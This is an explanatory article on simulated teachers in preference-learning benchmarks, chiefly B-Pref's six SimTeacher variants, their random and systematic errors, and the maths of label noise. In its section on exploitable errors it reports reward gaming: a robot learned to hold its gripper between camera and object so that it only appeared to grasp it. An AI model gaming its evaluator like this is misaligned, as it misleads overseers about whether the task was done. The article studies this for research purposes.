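# Simulated teachers in preference-learning benchmarks: random errors and systematic errors

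## What is a simulated teacher, and why do benchmarks use one?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is not clear what formula would work for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and that a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a teacher, who compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The agent learns what to aim for from many such answers.

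A simulated teacher is a program that takes the place of the person who would teach the agent in the intended use. It computes its answers from the true reward, which is the reward function built into the benchmark task. The agent never sees the true reward while it trains, but the experimenter uses it at the end to score what the agent has learned.

### The loop

The agent first acts more or less at random, and the system stores what happened. It then draws pairs of segments, which are short sequences of states and actions, from this store. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a human teacher sees each segment as a video clip of one or two seconds. The teacher can pick either segment, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. The system then fits a reward model, usually a neural network that gives a number to each state and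 action, to all the answers so far. The agent trains on those numbers as if they were the real reward. As its behaviour changes, it produces new kinds of segment for the teacher to compare, and the process repeats.

It matters that comparisons are collected repeatedly during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent pursued that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same few moves.

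The choice of questions also matters, though less reliably. The same team trained three reward models and asked about the pairs on which they disagreed most, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), now a common baseline algorithm, added a phase before the first question in which the agent tries to reach as many different states as it can. The reason is that clips of a robot twitching at random are hard for a person to judge and give the reward model little information.

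This method lets an agent learn from a small amount of human judgement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The person spent less than an hour on them, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience. So the teacher sees only a small part of what the agent does, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

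### From answers to numbers

A comparison contains no numbers, and the agent needs numbers to train on. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's numbers over segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. The model assumes that the teacher prefers A with probability

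P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If both segments have the same sum, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 in A's favour gives about 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often the stronger one wins.

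To fit the reward model, the system adjusts it until the probabilities agree as well as possible with the recorded answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. Let y be 1 if the teacher chose A and 0 if the teacher chose B. Then the loss for that pair is

loss = −[ y log P(A over B) + (1 − y) log P(B over A) ],

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model currently puts A ahead by 1. If the teacher picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the teacher picks B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the gap or reverses it. Should the teacher see this one pair a hundred times and choose A on 73 of them, the loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. A teacher who sometimes errs on close calls therefore does no violence to the model, since the frequency of the errors shows how close the call was.

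The formula fits people less well when the choice is easy. At a gap of 10, it gives the wrong answer a chance of about 1 in 22,000, but people press the wrong button far more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the human answers at random on 10% of questions, so the chance of a wrong answer never falls below about 1 in 20, however large the gap.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several teachers who want different things, but still starts from the same formula and loss. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, to produce answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a study of language models, a large reward model trained on real human feedback scores two replies to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability, and a random draw with that probability decides which reply the simulated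 human chose.

### Why benchmarks do without people

The first reason is that a program answers at once, while a person needs several seconds per question. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over an average question, and a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their work. That is affordable for one training run. The team estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about $36 of labour at the American minimum wage, against about $25 of computing. But a benchmark has to repeat its runs for every task and algorithm, because reinforcement learning gives different results from one run to the next. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning that much later work builds on, reports ten runs for each setting, with up to 2,000 questions per run on its walking tasks and up to 20,000 on its robot-arm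 tasks. At four seconds an answer, a person would need about 22 hours to test one algorithm on one walking task, and over 200 hours on one robot-arm task. Any change to the algorithm would mean starting again.

Results with human teachers also tend to rest on little data. In the 2017 robotics experiments, each curve for human feedback shows a single run, while the curves for simulated feedback average five. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers did the labelling because time was short, and on another, the agent's progress was irregular because one contractor had strayed from the labelling schedule. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that with only a few human participants, a chance result can be mistaken for a real one. A program can also treat every competing algorithm alike, and *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement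 Learning* (2020) gives this consistency from run to run as a reason for using a simulated teacher.

The second reason, which would apply even if human labour were free, is that scoring an agent requires knowing the reward function it was supposed to learn. Researchers can't observe a person's reward function directly. For the backflip, they had no reward function to score against, so they could only publish videos and let people judge. With a simulated teacher, the experimenter chooses the reward function and therefore knows it. Lee and colleagues take the average true return (the sum of true rewards over an episode) of the agent that learned from preferences and divide it by the average true return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A score of 0.8 means that the first agent achieved 80% of the second agent's return. On the robot-arm tasks, they count successes instead.

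The benchmark's reward is "true" only by stipulation, and it can miss what people want. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that an agent trained on the built-in reward of a standard walking task reached the maximum score using only one leg. It took 200 human comparisons to train a simulated walker that used both. This hardly matters for testing algorithms, as long as the teacher and the final score use the same function. But success with a simulated teacher shows only that the algorithm recovered that function, whether or not the function reflects what people want.

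### The price: someone has to invent the mistakes

Unlike a person, a simulated teacher makes only the mistakes that its designer programs into it, and for several years most designers programmed none. They usually used an oracle teacher, which always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their contractors. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used one for most of the experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They estimated that preferences yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work, which makes a simulated teacher attractive. The main results for *PEBBLE* also come from an oracle.

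Some earlier work did include imperfect feedback. Ibarz and colleagues also studied how noisy labels affect learning, and *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* has a setting that makes its simulated teacher give random feedback part of the time. Still, when Lee and colleagues introduced *B-Pref*, they wrote that the main earlier methods had been tested with a perfectly rational teacher. They called this unrealistic and supplied six simulated teachers, one perfectly rational (the oracle) and five that each differ from it in one way.

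Other papers have since adopted this approach. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the *B-Pref* errors to a setting where people judge one segment at a time. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) also starts with a program that answers correctly from the true reward, then corrupts 10% to 40% of its labels.

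A benchmark with a simulated teacher can test an agent only against the mistakes its designer thought of. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways in which human labellers differ from its oracle: they give less informative kinds of answer, they label less of the data, and their labels contain noise. The experiments then study noise, partly because adding it was already an established way to make an oracle more realistic. This is a sensible choice, and noise is also the easiest human failing to program, since flipping labels at random takes one line of code. A teacher that an agent can fool is harder to program because the designer has to decide what fools it.

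### Random, systematic and exploitable error

A random error is a wrong answer due to chance, where the correct answer is still more likely for every pair. For example, a judge at a baking contest might occasionally tick the wrong box by accident, but over many rounds the better cake wins most of the time. The simplest version is uniform noise, which flips every label with the same probability. Random errors can also be more common on close comparisons, as when the Bradley-Terry formula generates the answers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) tests both versions and points out that uniform flips corrupt easy and hard comparisons alike.

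A systematic error recurs in the same direction for the same kind of behaviour, so asking again does not cancel it. A wine taster who dislikes white wine will rank a poor red above a good white every time. The crudest way to simulate this is to reverse the teacher's whole scale. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each simulated expert a rationality constant, which multiplies the reward difference before it enters the formula. When two items differ in reward by 1, an expert with a constant of 1 picks the better item 73% of the time, an expert with a constant of 0 picks it 50% of the time, and an expert with a constant of −1 picks it only 27% of the time. Real biases are usually narrower than this, and the taster who dislikes white wine may still be an excellent judge of reds.

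An exploitable error is a systematic error that rates some behaviour the learner can produce above truly better behaviour. A bias is not exploitable if the learner can't produce the behaviour it favours. For example, a grower whose land bears only white grapes loses when a wine taster is prejudiced against white wine, but can't take advantage of that prejudice. In contrast, if a schoolteacher unknowingly gives higher marks to longer essays, a pupil who discovers this can pad their essays and get higher marks for worse work. The pupil needn't intend any deceit, since it is enough to repeat whatever earned the better mark last time.

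In preference learning, the agent searches for whatever behaviour the reward model rates highest, and the reward model learns about the task only from the teacher's answers. The agent can therefore learn to earn high ratings without doing the task. OpenAI reported a case with human teachers in which a robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

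Benchmarks with simulated teachers can measure precisely how much true return an algorithm loses when labels are wrong at random, and researchers use these measurements as evidence that a method will cope with human feedback. But an algorithm that copes well with random errors may have no defence against errors that the agent can find and exploit.

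## How does B-Pref simulate a fallible teacher, and which errors hurt most?

*B-Pref* simulates all six of its teachers with one short program, SimTeacher, which takes two segments and returns an answer. Five settings control how it answers. Each of the five imperfect teachers differs from the oracle in only one setting, so that Lee and colleagues could trace a drop in an agent's score to a single flaw.

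### How SimTeacher answers

For every pair, SimTeacher goes through the same four steps in the same order:

1. If even the better segment earns less than a skip threshold, it gives no answer and the system discards the pair. A person who sees two useless clips might also decline to compare them.
2. If the two sums of true reward differ by less than an equal threshold, it calls a tie. The label is then 0.5 for each segment, instead of 1 for one and 0 for the other.
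3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, and the better a segment is, the more likely it is to win the draw.
4. With probability ε it swaps the answer it has just drawn, like a person who presses the wrong button.

The draw in step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions, β and γ:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(D(A) − D(B)))), where

D(A) = γ^(H−1)·r₁ + γ^(H−2)·r₂ + … + γ·r_(H−1) + r_H.

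Here H is the number of steps in a segment, and r₁ to r_H are the true rewards at each step of segment A. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, D(A) is the ordinary sum of the rewards, and at lower values later steps count for more. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the simulated teacher picks the segment with the larger D. At β = 0 the teacher is equally likely to pick either segment, and as β grows towards infinity the probability that it picks the one with the larger D approaches 1.

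The skip test comes before the equal test, so the teacher discards a pair of equally worthless segments instead of calling it a tie. Step 4 swaps only sampled preferences, so a tie can never become a wrong answer. If the sampled preference favours the better segment with probability p, the final answer favours it with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The discount applies only in step 3, so the skip and equal tests use undiscounted sums for every teacher.

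The oracle has an infinite β, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at 0. Stoc (short for stochastic) sets β to 1, Mistake sets ε to 0.1, Myopic sets γ to 0.9, and Skip and Equal each raise one threshold above 0. The code that Lee and colleagues published calls Stoc the "noisy" teacher and writes the infinite β as −1, which is only a flag for a perfectly rational teacher. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, by contrast, a constant of −1 reverses the expert's whole scale. The appendix of the *B-Pref* paper gives ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to the oracle. This is a misprint, since the main text and the code both have 0.1.

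Fixed thresholds would not suit Skip and Equal, because a gap of 1 point may be large on one task and tiny on another. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the threshold to the agent's current performance:

threshold = (H / T) · R_avg · 0.1,

where T is the number of steps in an episode and R_avg is the average true return of the current agent. Since H/T is the share of an episode that one segment covers, the first two factors give the reward of an average segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that. For 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, it is 0.5 points when the agent earns 100 per episode and 4.5 points when it earns 900. The standard therefore rises as the agent improves. Two clips that Skip would have compared early in training may both fall below the threshold later on.

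### One pair, six answers

Suppose that two segments have three steps each. Segment A earns falling rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and segment B earns rising rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the agent currently earns 500 per episode, so an average segment earns 3/1,000 × 500 = 1.5, which makes the threshold 0.15.

| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Answer |
|---|---|---|
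| Oracle | none | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A with probability 0.525 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | skip threshold 0.15 | A |
| Equal | equal threshold 0.15 | tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

Segment A earns 1.3 in total and B earns 1.2, so the oracle picks A. The gap is 0.1, so Stoc picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.525, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Mistake takes the oracle's answer and swaps it one time in ten. Skip also picks A, because it discards a pair only when both totals are below 0.15. Equal calls a tie, because the gap is under its threshold.

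The Myopic teacher multiplies the three rewards by 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A's total is then 0.729 + 0.27 + 0.1 = 1.099, and B's is 0.162 + 0.36 + 0.6 = 1.122. The order reverses because A's high first reward is reduced by 19%, while B's high last reward keeps its full value.

The discount has a larger effect on full-length segments than on a three-step example. On the walking tasks, a segment has 50 steps, and the weights fall from 1 for the last step to 0.006 for the first. The last ten steps carry about two thirds of the total weight, compared with one fifth if all steps were weighted equally. The first 25 steps carry about 7%. On the robot-arm tasks, where segments have 25 steps, the last ten carry 70%.

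### Stoc makes more errors on some tasks than on others

Mistake gives the wrong answer on 10% of questions in every task. Stoc's error rate depends on the reward gap in points, and whoever wrote the task's reward function chose the scale of those points. If the designer of the example had multiplied every reward by 10, the clips would show the same behaviour, but the gap between A and B would be 1 instead of 0.1, and the chance of a wrong answer would fall from 47.5% to 27%. With every reward multiplied by 100, the gap would be 10 and the chance about 1 in 22,000.

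*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same effect to control noise. Its simulated labeller divides the gap by a temperature, so raising the temperature has the same effect as lowering β. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so a labeller that ranked a pair correctly 90% of the time would then rank it correctly only 75% of the time.

*B-Pref* uses β = 1 throughout, but the reward scales differ between tasks. The walking tasks give at most 1 point per step and the arm tasks at most 10. If two clips differ by a tenth of the maximum clip reward, the gap on a walking task is 5 points, and Stoc is wrong about once in 150 questions. On an arm task the gap is 25 points, and Stoc is practically never wrong. The error rate also changes during training. A walker that scores 50 points per episode averages about 2.5 points per clip, so its early clips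 often differ by a point or less, and Stoc gets more than a quarter of those comparisons wrong.

The way the learner chooses its questions probably adds to this. When it asks about the pairs it is least sure of, it tends to pick close calls, which are where Stoc errs. Lee and colleagues found a sign of this on one of the walking tasks, where the Equal teacher declared more ties on pairs chosen for uncertainty than on pairs chosen in other ways.

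Results for Stoc and Mistake therefore can't be compared as though both teachers made the same number of errors. Lee and colleagues used an adaptive threshold to account for reward scale in Skip and Equal. The same correction would have worked for Stoc, since dividing the reward gap by the reward of an average segment would make the teacher's error rate independent of the reward's units.

### What kind of error each teacher makes

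Stoc and Mistake both err at random, but Stoc errs mostly on close pairs, while Mistake errs equally often on all pairs. According to *Residual Reward Models*, Mistake also produces labels that no reward function can explain. Suppose segment A is better than B, and B is better than C. Mistake prefers the better segment in each pair 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate implies a reward gap of 2.2 between A and B and another 2.2 between B and C. The gap between A and C is then 4.4, which means A should be preferred to C 98.8% of the time. Mistake prefers it only 90% of the time, so no set of rewards fits all three frequencies. Stoc's answers fit the model exactly because the model generates them.

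A wrong label on an obvious pair also has a larger effect on the reward model than one on a close pair. If the model already scores the better segment 10 higher than the other, a correct label adds almost nothing to the loss, while a wrong one adds about 10, and training reduces that loss by shrinking a gap that was correct. Stoc hardly ever mislabels such obvious pairs.

Skip and Equal make no errors in this sense. Skip sometimes withholds an answer and Equal sometimes rates the two segments as equally good, but neither ever prefers the worse segment, so Lee and colleagues count both teachers' labels as correct.

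Of B-Pref's six simulated teachers, only Myopic errs systematically. It favours clips that end well over clips that begin well, so when it misjudges a pair, it gives the same wrong answer every time, and repeated questions can't remove the error.

An agent can't easily benefit from this error, though, because it does not decide where a clip starts and ends. Suppose one agent keeps repeating the rewards of segment A (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, ...) and another keeps repeating those of segment B. A three-step clip can start at any of three points in the cycle. Myopic values the first agent's possible clips at 1.099, 1.233 and 1.191, and the second agent's at 1.122, 1.064 and 1.066. Of the nine possible pairings, Myopic ranks eight correctly and gets only the pair in the example wrong.

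The same holds for longer segments. When the system cuts clips at random points, a given moment of behaviour sometimes falls at the end of a clip, where it counts fully, and sometimes at the start, where it counts for almost nothing. Myopic's error is systematic for a given pair of clips, but it largely averages out over many clips, except for moments near the beginning or end of an episode. An agent with the higher true return therefore also tends to have the higher average value under Myopic's weighting.

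### The experiments

Lee and colleagues used four tasks. In Walker and Quadruped, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated body with two or four legs has to walk. In Button Press and Sweep Into, from Meta-world, a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole.

B-Pref ran two algorithms with every teacher. PEBBLE keeps all of the agent's past experience for training and recalculates the rewards in it whenever the reward model changes. PrefPPO rebuilds the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues on PPO, a newer learning algorithm that uses only fresh experience. To make the comparison fair, both began with the exploration phase that PEBBLE introduced, and the teacher compared the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. The algorithms had no information about which teacher they were given, and they fitted the reward model with the same formula and loss each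 time.

The scores are normalised returns, or success rates on the arm tasks, after training has levelled off. For each setting, the paper reports the interquartile mean of ten runs. This averages the middle half of the results, so one lucky or failed run has little effect.

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most settings, by a wide margin on the arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, and often badly with Mistake and Stoc. Later papers mostly cite the result for Mistake. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) both start from the finding that an agent can do much worse when 10% of the labels are wrong.

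The scores in *B-Pref* appear as charts. For numbers one can turn to Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, who reran both algorithms with all six teachers and ten runs per setting. They average the normalised return over the whole of training, so an agent that learns slowly scores lower even if it ends up equally good. Their results for PEBBLE, with the largest number of labels they tried on each task, were:

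| Task and number of labels | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Stoc | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sweep Into, 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The standard deviations between runs lie between 0.13 and 0.28, so the large losses are meaningful here but a difference of 0.05 is not. Mistake lowered the agent's score by about 40% on Quadruped and by half on Sweep Into, and it gave the lowest score on all four tasks. Stoc lowered the score as much as Mistake on Quadruped but little or not at all on the arm tasks. This would be expected if Stoc rarely errs where the rewards are large, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

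Wrong labels hurt PrefPPO less. With the Mistake teacher, its score fell from 1.0 to 0.92 on Walker and from 1.1 to 0.89 on Quadruped. On the arm tasks it scored only 0.16 to 0.18 even with the oracle, so its score had little room to fall.

More flipped labels do more harm. Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE on Button Press with a Mistake teacher. PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time when the teacher flipped 10% of labels, but 22% of the time when the teacher flipped 30%, even though it received twice as many labels in the second case.

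### Why a perfect teacher was not always the best

On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that agents learned more from Equal and Skip than from the oracle. Metcalf and colleagues also report higher scores with Equal (1.1) and Skip (1.0) than with the oracle (0.94), but they describe the two teachers differently. Their Skip discards a random 10% of pairs, and their Equal calls a tie only when the gap is below 0.5% of the average return. Cheng and colleagues, who keep to the original design, report returns of 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip, against 620 with the oracle. The advantage appeared in three separate sets of experiments, but its size is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues ran each setting only five times and the oracle's results varied widely.

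Equal and Skip can help the reward model even though they express fewer preferences than the oracle. The oracle's labels show which segment is better, but not by how much. Segments with total rewards of 1.3 and 1.2 get the same label as segments with 40 and 2, and in both cases the reward model lowers its loss by pushing its predicted sums for the two segments as far apart as it can. A tie label gives the lowest loss when those sums are equal, so Equal provides a rough measure of distance that the oracle leaves out. With Skip, the reward model doesn't have to rank one failure above another. Lee and colleagues don't test these explanations, and the effect may depend on the task, since they report it for hard ones like Quadruped.

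Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which pairs to show the teacher. On Quadruped, the methods that chose pairs the reward model was uncertain about did best, even though these pairs drew the most ties. Choosing pairs for their variety did no better than choosing them at random. Shifting questions toward the start or end of training did not make much difference on most tasks.

### Label smoothing

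Label smoothing is a simple precaution against wrong labels that Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues had both used. It replaces labels of 1 with 0.95 and labels of 0 with 0.05. Making the gaps between predicted rewards ever larger then no longer keeps lowering the reward model's loss, and one wrong label on an obvious pair does less damage. Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing with PEBBLE and the Mistake teacher on Walker, using 500 questions and five runs, and found only a marginal difference.

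A possible reason is that these values assume an error rate of 5%, while Mistake errs 10% of the time. A more basic weakness is that smoothing treats every label alike, so it makes the reward model less sure of the 90% that are right as well as the 10% that are wrong. Cheng and colleagues, whose method tries to filter out wrong labels, found smoothing just as weak when the teacher flipped 30% of answers. On Walker, PEBBLE's return was 431 without smoothing and 425 with it, and on Quadruped it was 125 without and 117 with.

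### How much harm does Myopic do?

Lee and colleagues summarize their results by grouping Oracle, Equal and Skip as teachers with correct labels and Mistake and Stoc as teachers with wrong ones. Myopic, the only teacher with a systematic error, is in neither group. They plot its scores but do not discuss them.

With plenty of labels, the Myopic teacher seems to do little harm. In the table above, it lowers PEBBLE's results by between 0.01 and 0.06, which is within the variation between runs, while Mistake lowers them by between 0.09 and 0.39. The five runs by Cheng and colleagues are less uniform. Myopic made no difference on Quadruped (623 against 620 for the oracle) or on Button Press, where the agent succeeded almost every time with either teacher. On Walker it lowered the return from 877 to 763, about as much as a Mistake teacher did with 10% flips (749). Returns on Walker also varied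 far more between runs with Myopic than with the oracle.

When labels are scarce, Myopic looks worse. Metcalf and colleagues also ran PEBBLE on Walker with 250 labels, where it scored 0.59 with the oracle, 0.43 with Myopic and 0.41 with Mistake. On Quadruped they varied the number of labels from 50 to 2,000. With the three largest amounts, PEBBLE scored:

| Labels on Quadruped | Oracle | Myopic | Stoc | Mistake |
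|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

With 500 labels, agents trained by the three flawed teachers perform about equally well. With 2,000, the agent trained by Myopic matches the one trained by the oracle, while those trained by Mistake and Stoc have hardly improved. This is surprising because Mistake and Stoc make random errors, which should fade as labels accumulate. Myopic's error may mostly even out over clips cut at different points, in which case it behaves much like noise and more clips help the learner overcome it. For Mistake and Stoc, 2,000 labels were evidently too few on this task. Most pairs are labeled only once, so a wrong label persists unless labels on similar pairs outweigh it.

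Myopic's mild results also call for caution because this teacher may give few wrong answers once an agent can walk. Discounting changes an answer only when the reward rises or falls within the clip. A walker with a steady gait earns nearly the same reward at every step, so the last ten steps are a fair sample of all fifty. *B-Pref* specifies what causes each teacher's errors, but this sets the error rate only for Mistake.

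In these experiments, one mild systematic error, which an agent can hardly exploit, did less harm than flipping a tenth of the labels. We can conclude little from this about whether systematic errors in general are more or less dangerous than random ones.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Each teacher in *B-Pref* has a single flaw, but a person may be careless, short-sighted and undecided at once. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of their teachers accurately models a human, and point out that SimTeacher can easily combine several flaws. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five flaws to every question.

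The flaws interact, so the result for all five together can't be worked out by adding up the results for each. With all five settings switched on, SimTeacher would label segments A and B a tie at the second step, before using β, γ or ε. With the two thresholds off, Myopic's preference for B would enter Stoc's formula as a gap of only 0.023, and the teacher would pick A about 49.5% of the time. The systematic error would remain, but the random errors would almost hide it.

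Even a simulated teacher that combined all these errors would make only a few kinds of mistake. Li and colleagues call these error models simple and turn to errors that depend on the behaviour shown. Cheng and colleagues note that good results with several simulated teachers make good results with people more likely, but they want noise models that are closer to human errors.

The tasks are also easier to perceive than most real ones, because the agent receives exact measurements of its own joints and of the objects around it instead of a camera image. The true reward changes at every step instead of arriving only when the task is complete. Lee and colleagues chose this setup to keep other difficulties out of the comparison, and they suggest camera images for later work.

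Metcalf and colleagues took up that suggestion and trained agents from images, which made the task much harder. With 1,000 correct labels on Walker, PEBBLE scored 0.11 from images, compared with 0.85 from exact measurements. But the researchers changed only what the agent sees. All the labels in their image experiments still came from the oracle, which adds up the true rewards.

Every teacher in *B-Pref* starts from the true reward for every step. Stoc adds randomness, Mistake sometimes reports the opposite of the preference the reward implies, and Myopic weights the steps unevenly. Because their answers depend on the reward and not on how a step looks, an agent can't mislead them by making a bad step look good. If a robot arm blocked the view of the object it was supposed to grasp, SimTeacher would give the same answer as if the view were clear.

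## Why do more labels cure random errors but not systematic ones?

On Quadruped, extra labels helped PEBBLE much more when they came from Myopic, whose errors are systematic, than when they came from Mistake, whose errors are random. In theory the opposite should happen, because random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, while a systematic error stays in the average no matter how many labels the teacher gives. But this reasoning rests on conditions that real learners only partly meet.

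### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a teacher prefers segment A to segment B with probability p and then flips each answer with probability ε. As in the last step of SimTeacher, the final answer is A with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

*ROPO* (2024), a paper on training language models, derives the same formula for the preferences that a model learns from flipped labels. The effect is easier to see after subtracting one half from both sides:

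p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Random flips multiply every preference's distance from 50:50 by the same factor. With 10% flips the factor is 0.8, so a preference of 60% becomes 58% and one of 90% becomes 82%. As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the factor is positive and the better segment is still more likely to be chosen. At one half, the labels contain no information. Above one half, every preference reverses, and anyone who knew this could restore the right order by swapping each label.

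The learner now has to detect a smaller lead. If the teacher answers the same question n times, A's expected lead over B grows in proportion to n, but the random fluctuation in that lead grows only in proportion to √n, so their ratio is proportional to (p′ − ½)√n. Flips multiply p′ − ½ by 1 − 2ε. To keep the same ratio, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

The table shows what this means for a pair on which the teacher prefers the better segment 60% of the time before any flips.

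| Labels flipped | Share of answers for the better segment | Labels for a majority vote that is right 95% of the time | 1/(1 − 2ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | about 65 | 1 |
| 10% | 58% | about 103 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 56% | about 185 | 2.78 |
| 30% | 54% | about 420 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 52% | about 1,690 | 25 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but uses the Bradley-Terry formula and the same kind of loss. For a simple class of models, their upper bound on the error in the learned parameters grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so holding the bound constant takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The bound applies to a learner that knows the flip rate ε and corrects for it.

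The correction replaces the loss for each label with

[(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

This equals the loss on the clean labels when averaged over the random flips. Chowdhury and colleagues tested it on a model that continues film reviews. The true reward came from a program that rates how positive a text is, and they flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. The corrected method reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO with clean labels. With flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing reached 0.83. By the formula, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough for this task. The task was also easy, because the researchers had removed all pairs with nearly equal rewards.

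The factor of 1.56 for 10% flips looks too small compared with the results for Mistake. On Quadruped, PEBBLE did about as well with 500 labels from the oracle as with 2,000 from Mistake, a factor of about four. One reason is that the formula compares a noisy teacher with a noisier one, whereas the oracle has no noise. A single label from the oracle settles a pair, but a majority vote needs five answers from Mistake to be right 99% of the time. The formula also assumes that the learner uses its labels efficiently, which a neural network with one label per pair may not do.

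### The condition for errors to cancel

Repeated questions lead to the correct order if, for every pair, the probability of a correct answer is above one half. This probability can vary from pair to pair. Uniform noise is the special case in which it is the same for every pair.

For more labels to correct the errors, most labels must be right on each kind of pair, not just overall. A teacher whose labels are 90% correct might make all of its errors on one kind of pair and get that kind wrong every time. More labels would then make the learner more confident in the wrong order for those pairs.

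Stoc meets the condition, since the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better segment a probability above one half whenever the rewards differ. But when the rewards are close, a majority vote can need many answers. For the pair in the earlier example, which Stoc gets right 52.5% of the time, the vote needs about 1,080 answers to be right 95% of the time. Errors on such pairs matter little, because the agent loses almost no reward by confusing two nearly equal segments. Mistake also meets the condition.

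Myopic does not meet the condition, since it prefers the worse segment in that example every time. Its good results with many labels are still compatible with the theory, because its errors largely average out over clips cut at different points. It therefore mostly meets the condition for the behaviours the agent has to choose between.

### Random flips can still produce a wrong order

In a reward model, the gap between segments A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Uniform flips break this relationship because they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. If the true gap is 2, a Bradley-Terry teacher prefers the better segment 88% of the time. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers that rate to 80.5%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.415. A gap of 5 shrinks to 2.14, and no gap, however large, appears larger than 2.2.

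Suppose segment A is 5 points better than C, B is 4 points better than C, and D lies halfway between B and C. A is then 1 point better than B. The system asks a teacher with 10% flips to compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, with no limit on the number of labels. The fitted reward places A 2.14 above C. It places B 1.415 above D and D 1.415 above C, which puts B 2.83 above C and so ranks it above A. The teacher favoured the better segment most of the time in all three comparisons, so more labels on these pairs would not correct the ranking. Adding equally many direct comparisons of A with B restores the right order, as does correcting the loss for a known flip rate.

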